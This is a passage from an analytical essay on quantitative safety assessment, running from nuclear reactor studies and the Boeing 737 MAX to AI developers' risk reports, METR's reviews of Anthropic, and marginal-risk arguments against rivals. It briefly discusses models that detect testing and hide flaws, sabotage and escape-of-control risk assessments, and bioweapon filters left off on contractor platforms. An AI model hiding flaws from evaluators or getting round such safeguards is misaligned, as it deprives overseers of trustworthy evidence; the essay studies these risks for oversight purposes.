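| US, to date | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| World, to date | 20,000 | 1 | 5 |

The five are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. Including partial melts at some early reactors would raise the count. The world rate is about one in 4,000, which is five times the estimate and at the edge of the study's range. Counting Fukushima as one accident lowers the rate to one in 6,700. The comparison is a little unfair, since the study covered only American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design.

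The American record alone can't show whether the estimate was right. After half a century, one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 900 to one in 200,000. That range includes both reassuring and alarming estimates.

Fukushima illustrates the common-cause problem. A single tsunami flooded the backup power and disabled cooling at three reactors, and all three melted down. An analyst who treated the reactors as independent, each with a one-in-20,000 chance of melting down in a given year, would have expected all three to melt down in the same year about once in eight trillion years. Lewis and colleagues had doubted the 1975 study's conclusion that events such as earthquakes and fires added almost nothing to the risk.

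In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, far above what the plant could withstand. Managers doubted the assumptions and asked for more study instead of building defences. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure only days before the disaster.

### Hazards that fixed rules missed

The best evidence for risk analysis is its findings about the causes of accidents. In the 1970s, American safety rules focused on sudden breaks in a reactor's largest pipes. The Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks, routine disturbances that force a shutdown, and human error were important sources of risk. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect this finding.

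The accident began with a routine disturbance. A valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. So the study had identified the right kind of danger, even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable. It also highlighted the danger of losing both outside and backup power, and in 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to cope with such a loss for a limited time.

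Estimates of human error remained a weak point. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, objected that plant risk studies assumed workers made far fewer mistakes than operating experience showed. But the NRC did improve its procedures. In 1989 it drafted a five-plant successor to the 1975 study and commissioned a peer review before relying on the results.

Companies can also use these estimates to relax a requirement. Under NRC guidance from 1998, the agency will generally consider a change to a plant's licence if the calculated chance of core damage rises by less than one in a million a year. The guidance also requires backup protection and safety margins, so the agency does not decide on the calculation alone.

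Risk analysis is now part of a much broader attempt to loosen nuclear regulation. In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. In the order, Trump criticises the agency for guarding against remote risks at too great a cost. He calls for thresholds that would focus safety reviews on realistic risks, and for decisions on new reactors within 18 months.

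Lewis and colleagues also wanted the NRC to concentrate on the largest risks, so doing this does not necessarily make oversight lax. But they advised against relying on absolute probabilities without adequate data, and a new reactor design has no operating record. If the regulator can drop a hazard from the review just because its calculated probability is low, it may never examine the assumption that produced the low figure.

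### How Boeing classified the 737 MAX's software

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. One faulty sensor could activate MCAS, as happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

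Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two levels below catastrophic, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. A major failure is allowed to happen about once in 100,000 flight-hours. If the 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 each flew 3,000 hours a year, that limit would allow about 12 such failures a year across the fleet. The limit for a catastrophic failure would allow about one every 860 years.

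The classification also meant that Boeing did not have to protect MCAS against the failure of a single sensor, which a "catastrophic" classification would have required. After the crashes, the FAA (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor first among the aircraft's safety issues.

Boeing chose "major" because it assumed that pilots would quickly notice the nose going down and correct it. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor, which would also have shaken the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The NTSB found that pilots who faced all this at once did not react as Boeing had assumed.

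Boeing had evidence against its assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance expected a response within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that at least six internal Boeing documents mentioned the test but that Boeing found no record of telling the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but much of it relies on Boeing's and the FAA's own documents.

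The FAA let selected Boeing employees, in a unit led by a Boeing vice president, carry out some of its certification work. Boeing also wrote the safety assessments that the FAA reviewed. Current AI laws divide the work similarly, but the FAA had far more experience with aircraft than any government has with frontier AI. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

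After the first crash, Boeing reviewed its work on MCAS and found gaps. For example, it had not repeated a failure analysis after changing the design. Boeing concluded that none of the gaps broke FAA rules, and the FAA agreed. A company can therefore comply with a numerical safety rule and still build a dangerous aircraft if it initially puts a failure in the wrong category.

### The estimate made between the crashes

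Five weeks after the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, MCAS would cause more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over 30 years. They assumed that the fleet would reach 4,800 aircraft and that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. The agency, which had already sent pilots emergency instructions and expected a fix by July 2019, let the aircraft keep flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes.

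The same estimate implies a much lower risk over a few months. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years come to one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying until July would add up to roughly 230 aircraft-years, so the implied chance of another crash before the fix was about 2%. If one pilot in ten responded wrongly, the chance would have been about 20%.

The FAA already had a reason to doubt the one-in-100 figure. Two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. The other had landed the same Lion Air aircraft safely on its previous flight. Two flights are a tiny sample, and the new instructions may have helped pilots, but neither point justifies much confidence that 99% of them would handle the fault. The committee could not establish which senior FAA officials knew of the estimate, and the agency's head of safety said he was unfamiliar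 with its details.

### How much the numbers contribute to safety

Airline travel is still extremely safe. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in six million. If a flight lasts two hours on average, that is about one per 12 million flight-hours. British regulators in the 1960s assumed one severe accident per million flight-hours.

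Numerical limits probably account for a modest share of the improvement, though nobody can say exactly how much, because regulators and airlines changed many other things in the same decades. The limits cover failures of aircraft systems, which the British regulators blamed for only a tenth of severe accidents. A joint FAA and industry study in 2002 found that human performance was still the main factor in accidents and that no method existed for calculating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. The FAA attributes the good record of aircraft systems to a combination of fail-safe design, engineering judgement and numerical guidance.

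Reports of minor incidents can reveal a wrong assumption before it leads to deaths, but only if someone acts on them. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and escaped serious damage. Operators at Three Mile Island never received a warning about the incident. After the accident, the industry set up an institute to share lessons between plants.

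Testing matters for the same reason, if it covers realistic conditions and the regulator sees the results. Boeing said in response to the House committee's report that the review of the redesigned MAX had involved 1,300 test flights, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). Congress also changed what manufacturers must explain. The FAA's 2024 guidance emphasises clearly documenting how systems can fail and how quickly pilots would respond, so that officials can question the assumption behind a classification.

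An AI regulator that copied only aviation's numerical limits would miss most of what makes flying safe. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would be easier to copy, because applying it doesn't require estimating a probability. A developer would have to assume that any one safeguard, such as the filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, had failed completely, and then show what else would prevent a catastrophe.

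## Whether AI developers' own risk findings withstand outside review

AI developers have let outsiders see some of the evidence behind their risk findings without a disaster forcing them to, whereas Boeing had no record of telling the FAA about the simulator test that contradicted its assumption about pilots. Many of the detailed public reviews are of Anthropic and come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR has twice agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was low or very low. But the first time it found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this, and the second time it thought the models might already have crossed a warning threshold.

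### What developers publish

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each report covers the main ways its models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards, and the risk that remains despite them. Each report must also contain a "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic makes this determination itself, and the policy prescribes no method for it. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest in early November.

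Anthropic's own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that appoints some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if its case relies heavily on comparison with rivals' models. At least 200 employees see the full text and can raise concerns, anonymously if they wish.

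Anthropic's policy requires outside review in two situations. The first is when a report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. The second is when the Trust asks for a review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not asked for one for the August report. Anthropic has also arranged several reviews voluntarily.

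Anthropic's policy page announcing version 3.0 says that Risk Reports "quantify risk" (Anthropic, 2026), but the headline ratings are words such as "low" and "very low". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case about misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, with eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely".

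Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. As an invented example, suppose experience with earlier models puts the chance of a hidden flaw at 10%, and tests would miss such a flaw one time in five. A clean test then lowers the chance to about 2%. But if the model can tell when it is being tested and hides the flaw four times in five, a clean test lowers the chance only to about 8%. Anthropic lists test awareness among the limitations of its case, but a reader can't tell from the wording alone how much it would change the conclusion.

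OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also rely mainly on capability thresholds described in words. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The scores measure written commitments, and Anthropic has rewritten its policy since, so they are a poor guide to whether any company's risk estimates were right.

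### The survey behind "very low"

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. The worry is that AI able to do the work of whole research teams could speed up weapons development, or AI development itself, so much that no one could respond in time.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It could no longer show this with tests, because the model did too well on most of them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, reasoning that a model that couldn't automate AI research was not about to automate weapons research either.

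METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that survey. The survey's main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%. Even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

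Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. It then reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR (2026) treated the miscounted answer as a significant problem. It said the accurate summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

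METR regarded the follow-ups themselves as a minor issue. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told respondents at the top that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and in the table with the main question it asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

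METR also objected that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them, a problem that better wording would not have solved. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they actually took 19% longer. The staff in Anthropic's survey had a harder task because they had to judge what the model might do with tools that did not exist yet.

METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully replacing researchers. If models ran every experiment, wrote all the code and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast. A survey about full replacement would not detect this. Anthropic also had not given evidence that AI research would be automated before other fields, such as weapons research, though METR thought it probably would be.

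Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied partly on its own tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Examples of the model's mistakes and other data that Anthropic had shared privately also helped. But METR found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish" the conclusion, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had no other evidence.

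That outside evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release would have had only the survey and any tests it could run itself, so METR's agreement with Anthropic is weaker support for this kind of self-assessment than it first appears.

### How the review worked

METR began its review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published in May. Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information and a general right to veto publication, but used neither.

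METR published two versions of its review. The original covered the report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest", which it had left out of its description of the improvements respondents were to imagine. METR dropped its complaints about these two omissions from the updated version but kept its main finding, because neither correction made the survey more informative.

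It recommended that future surveys include more staff, use neutral wording, and either offer an answer such as "below 1%" or let people write any percentage. It also recommended that Anthropic report measures that don't depend on opinion, such as how quickly its training methods were becoming more efficient. These changes would take little effort, and a company that wanted to know the answer, not just complete a procedure, would have had good reason to make most of them without prompting.

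### Filters that were off for eleven months

The clearest error in the February report concerned the filters that are supposed to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models, according to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and had around 133 million exchanges with the models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the outside firms that supplied the contractors.

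In the first section's invented example, safeguards that block 90% of a model's added help reduce the extra deaths from 200 a year to 20. If a tenth of attackers could reach the model without the safeguards, there would be 38 extra deaths a year. An analyst who measured the safeguards perfectly in the laboratory, but assumed that every attacker faced them, would underestimate the extra deaths by almost half.

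Anthropic later used one of its models to search the contractors' messages, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get dangerous answers, leaving 62 others. This suggests little or no harm resulted, though that conclusion depends on how well the model recognises a careful attacker.

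In August, Anthropic disclosed all this and retroactively raised its February rating for the risk, though no higher than "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Even if it had, it would probably have missed the problem, because Anthropic didn't know about it and couldn't have reported it. To find such a fault, an inspector would have to send test requests through every route into the model, including those customers never see.

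### Just under two

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", with less confidence than before. By then, its models were writing a "large majority" of the code it added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The threshold in Anthropic's policy is, roughly, AI progress at twice the fastest sustained pace reached before AI contributed much to the work. The doubling must plausibly be due to AI and look likely to lead to further acceleration.

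In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, however, its central estimate was just below 2, Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

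METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. However, METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement about the threshold was defensible, but it made a nearly even judgment look like a clear negative.

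This happens to match Claude Opus 4.5's score in the biology trials, which was also just under a warning level of 2. Two such results from one company prove little, but they show that a lot can depend on a difference far smaller than the margin of error.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, based on an index that combines many tests. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions. Most of the METR team judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase by October. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

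Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and writes in a personal capacity. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic also revised the threshold twice during the year, each time settling on the reading that is harder to meet. In April, it clarified that "doubling" referred to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. In informal polls in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats those polls as very loose evidence, but if the threshold had been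 based on productivity, it would have been much harder to argue that it had not been crossed.

Anthropic's reason for both changes is respectable, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, and making researchers faster doesn't necessarily cause that. But the two executives who approve the Risk Reports also propose changes to the policy, and the July change took effect a week before the date the August report covers. The board must approve such changes, which offers some protection, but directors lack an outsider's reason to object to a definition that is more convenient for the company.

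### Less power to veto, more redactions

METR's working terms have also changed. In September, METR (2026) summarised its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, for which it had relied mainly on information from Anthropic. In October, under terms agreed earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

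| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated research, February report | The report, private documents and answers to questions | Veto and redaction; redacted nothing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Scores on 212 tests, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Could edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
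| Misalignment, August report | The internal report only | Veto and redaction; redacted nothing |
| Pace of AI progress, October | Test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and staff interviews | Redaction; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six evaluators now work inside the company and can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's consent, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

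This is a real improvement, but the redactions limit what the public gains from it. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. They also mean that readers must rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. When Anthropic could veto a review, outsiders could check most of the reasoning in it. They can now be more confident that METR is saying what it thinks, but they are less able to check whether it is right.

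### Findings that cost the developer something

Developers sometimes publish findings that hurt them. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence might still support the lower rating. It also disclosed the missing filters, and it told METR about the unanswered survey question when it could have kept quiet. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier report on whether Opus 4.6 might undermine its developer's work, found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

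Admissions like these are much easier for a developer than withholding a product. It would be more impressive if a developer held back a popular model over a danger its customers would never notice, such as a small increase in the chance of a biological attack.

Less evidence is available for other companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. But one pilot provides little basis for comparing the companies, and Anthropic may look worse than its rivals mainly because it has exposed more of its reasoning to criticism.

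### Weak evidence or strategic understatement

A developer's evidence is weak if it could not have shown a high risk even if the risk were high. Anthropic's survey had this fault because respondents could not express a difference between 1% and 49%. A developer strategically understates a risk when it chooses a method, definition or wording because it makes the risk look lower. A developer can produce weak evidence without doing this, and METR does not accuse Anthropic of it.

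A risk estimate can be biased even when everyone involved is honest, if they check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones, as happened with JPMorgan's faulty spreadsheet. Anthropic went back to the five employees whose answers implied more risk, but METR does not report any similar check on the other eleven. If a fifth of all respondents had misunderstood the question, checking only the five would correct about one answer that was too high and leave about two that were too low.

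Most of the known errors at Anthropic, including the miscounted answer, the missing "modest" and the disabled filters, made the risk look lower than it should have. This may reflect a bias, but reviewers who are asked whether a "very low" rating is justified will naturally look for errors that make it too low. To confirm a bias, someone would have to search equally hard for errors that make the risk look too high, such as tests that exaggerate what a model can do in practice.

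Anthropic may also have less motive than before to rate its models' risks as low. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that early versions of the company's policy committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. Under the current version, crossing the threshold for automated research obliges the company to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its rivals, so a low rating now spares it less. If regulators attach heavier duties to these thresholds, the incentive to stay below them will grow, and a good record under voluntary rules will be a poor guide to how developers rate their models after that.

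Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. An outside body could ask several hundred employees for anonymous percentage estimates, giving half the original wording and half a neutral version. If the original wording produced much lower estimates, the survey's design would be at fault. If anonymous estimates were much higher than those given to managers, the pressure of working for the company would be a more likely explanation. The survey question had a three-month deadline, so researchers could have checked the forecasts against what Opus 4.6 could do by the summer. But "below 50%" is nearly useless for such a check, because a single negative outcome is consistent with every number in that range.

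Dated drafts would help a reviewer identify deliberate choices by showing whether ratings fell between the first draft and the published report, and whether the developer redefined a threshold before or after seeing results close to it. If most changes came after the results and made the threshold harder to reach, honest error would be a less plausible explanation. The reviewer could also compare what the developer tells the public, its managers and its investors about the same model. None of these accounts would be neutral, since investors like to hear about fast progress and the developer also has legal reasons to warn them of risks. But a consistent gap between the private and public estimates would still be hard to explain as a mistake.

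## Whether comparison with rivals can justify a rising total risk

METR and Anthropic were both judging how much risk Anthropic's own models pose, though they disagreed about the evidence. A developer can also concede that the risk from AI is high but argue that its model adds little, because rivals already offer equally dangerous models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework in October 2025 left room for this argument. The argument is good in some situations, but it can also let total risk rise a lot without any developer reporting a large increase.

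### How the baseline changes the answer

Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk, because testers can compare two models on the same task without knowing how often real attacks succeed. But they have to choose a baseline. In the first section's invented example, expected deaths with the new model are 300 a year. The table adds two more invented baselines, a human expert and the developer's previous model.

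| What attackers could use instead | Expected deaths a year with that | Extra deaths attributed to the new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 100 | 200 |
| The developer's previous model | 250 | 50 |
| A rival's model | 280 | 20 |
| A willing human expert | 400 | −100 |

With a limit of 100 extra deaths, the model fails against the first baseline and passes against the other three. It even looks like an improvement over a human expert. That comparison makes sense for a job the model will take over, such as reading X-rays, but little sense for terrorism, because very few experts would help a terrorist and a model can help thousands of people at once.

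*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defends comparing a new AI system with whatever it replaces. Organisations often can't score either system against the right answers, because those are expensive to obtain or arrive years later. Many old processes are also considered safe only by convention.

European transport regulation has a similar principle called GAMAB, a French abbreviation meaning "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues cite a description of it as requiring new systems to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If every new railway signalling system has to be at least as safe as the last, the risk from signalling cannot rise, and each improvement sets a higher standard for the next system.

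The rule works well for railways partly because new equipment usually replaces old equipment. A new AI model joins its rivals on the market, so total risk can rise even if the model is no more dangerous than any of them. The rule would also be hard for AI developers to meet, since a more capable model tends to be more useful to attackers, and safeguards would have to improve at least as fast. Still, a transport company could not use the rule to justify becoming less safe. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

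### Fifteen negligible increases

Suppose each release is allowed to raise the existing level of risk by up to 5%, which everyone regards as negligible. If every release adds the full 5%, the risk after 15 releases is about 2.08 times its starting level (1.05^15).

| Releases so far | Expected deaths a year | Increase over the previous release | Increase over a world without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
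| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 208 | 5% | 108% |

Five developers that each release three models a year would reach that total in one year. Each of their reports could truthfully describe the added risk as small.

Risk may not double as it does in the example, because some releases will reduce it, for instance by helping defenders fix software, and nobody has measured the typical change. A 5% change would be too small to measure. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress had a much wider margin of error than that, and estimates of catastrophic risk are less precise. A developer could therefore sincerely report "no meaningful increase" after every release and be wrong in the same direction each time.

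*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how the choice of baseline can hide a rising total risk. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. When developers use a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The paper also found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used, so a reader may not know whether "little added risk" is relative to 2023 or to last month.

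### What the policies allow

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it broadened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be "small".

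GovAI explains that before the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic committed by default to strong future safeguards but could weaken them if rivals had weaker ones. It now commits by default to a lower level of protection, which includes all the safeguards it already had, and promises the stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

This matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. The old policy kept the strong safeguards in place unless the company had grounds to weaken them. Now the stronger commitment begins only with "strong evidence" that all the relevant competitors can make a good case for safety, so uncertainty about rivals leaves the weaker level in place. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether its commitments apply.

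In exchange, the policy requires more openness. Anthropic must disclose when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. If it judges the industry's total risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain how its models compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

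These rules are useful, and none of the other policies described here requires anything like the approval that Anthropic's board and trust must give when marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision. But the rules apply only after Anthropic has decided that its argument depends on comparison with rivals. The responsible scaling officer decides how to interpret the policy and could therefore treat the comparison as a minor consideration, which would leave approval to that officer and the chief executive. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists the July version as current.

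OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

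The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer prevents two companies with this clause from undercutting each other indefinitely. It constrains them much less if a third company has almost no safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 90% of a model's added help to attackers and the third company's block 30%. OpenAI could drop to 35% and still be more protective than that company, limited only by its own judgment about "meaningful" risk.

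When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient, it also considers, as one factor, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models and their safeguards. The framework applies the conditions above to the adjustment clause but not to this routine judgment, so a comparison with rivals could influence a release without any announcement.

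OpenAI has not yet replaced the framework. The company called it "the foundation" of its approach in May 2026 and said in August that it would revise the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied it to the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

When Williams and colleagues compared the frameworks, the other four were vaguer. Google DeepMind had removed a sentence that made its adoption of safeguards depend on whether others adopted similar ones. But it could still reduce its security against theft for a model that was no more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon measured how much more a model helps than other available tools, which may include rivals' models.

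Under Meta's wording, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". On a literal reading, if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because an attacker without one could use the other.

Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who is exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause disease. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some countries would hold all five owners liable, and an AI company that weakened its safeguards because a rival's were weak might also be held liable. The company would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, since it had previously guarded against it.

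### The argument from competition

Anthropic defends its change by arguing that total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would determine the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

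A careful company's presence in the market can lower total risk if its users would otherwise move to a less careful rival. Suppose two models are equally capable, but one has safeguards that block 90% of the added help it would give attackers and the other has none. If all attackers used the first, there would be 20 extra deaths a year, and if all used the second, there would be 200. If half used each, there would be 110. If the careful company then withdrew and its users moved to the rival, the number would rise to 200. A regulator who stopped the careful company after looking only at the deaths its own model added would therefore make things worse.

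But the result depends on attackers staying with whichever model they already use. If they look for the weakest safeguards, they all use the careless company's model from the start, and there are 200 extra deaths whether or not the careful company stays. A company can weaken its own safeguards harmlessly only if attackers have already moved to a worse model, so it can't argue both that its presence keeps attackers away from that model and that its own safeguards no longer matter. Anthropic mainly relies on the value of its research and influence, which avoids this contradiction but is much harder to measure.

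Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers switch models so easily. Some won't know that a more dangerous model exists, and some will struggle to run it. Others could combine two models with different strengths and do more harm than with either alone. The argument is weaker for accidents, such as bad medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. It is strongest for models that anyone can download, since nobody can withdraw them. The EU's code of practice appears to accept such a comparison when a developer decides how well to protect a model from theft, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows it for other safeguards.

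One company's share of the danger may also be larger than the argument implies. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, points out that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so each one's share should be at least about a tenth of the total. A commenter objected that if three developers each independently had an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, removing one would only lower the total risk from 99.2% to 96%. If each had a 1% chance, however, removing one would lower the total from about 3% to about 2%. The arithmetic is right, but it means that a developer's contribution looks smallest when the others have already made disaster almost certain, so a rule based on marginal risk would be most permissive when the danger is greatest.

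### Would rivals fill the gap?

A pause is nearly useless if a rival would release a similar model next week. But if the rival is six months behind and the model would add 200 expected deaths a year, waiting for the rival to catch up would avoid about 100 of them, and the developer may also use the time to improve its safeguards. Anthropic accepts this in principle, since it promises to delay when it has a clear lead. But companies keep their progress secret, so Anthropic will rarely be sure that it has one.

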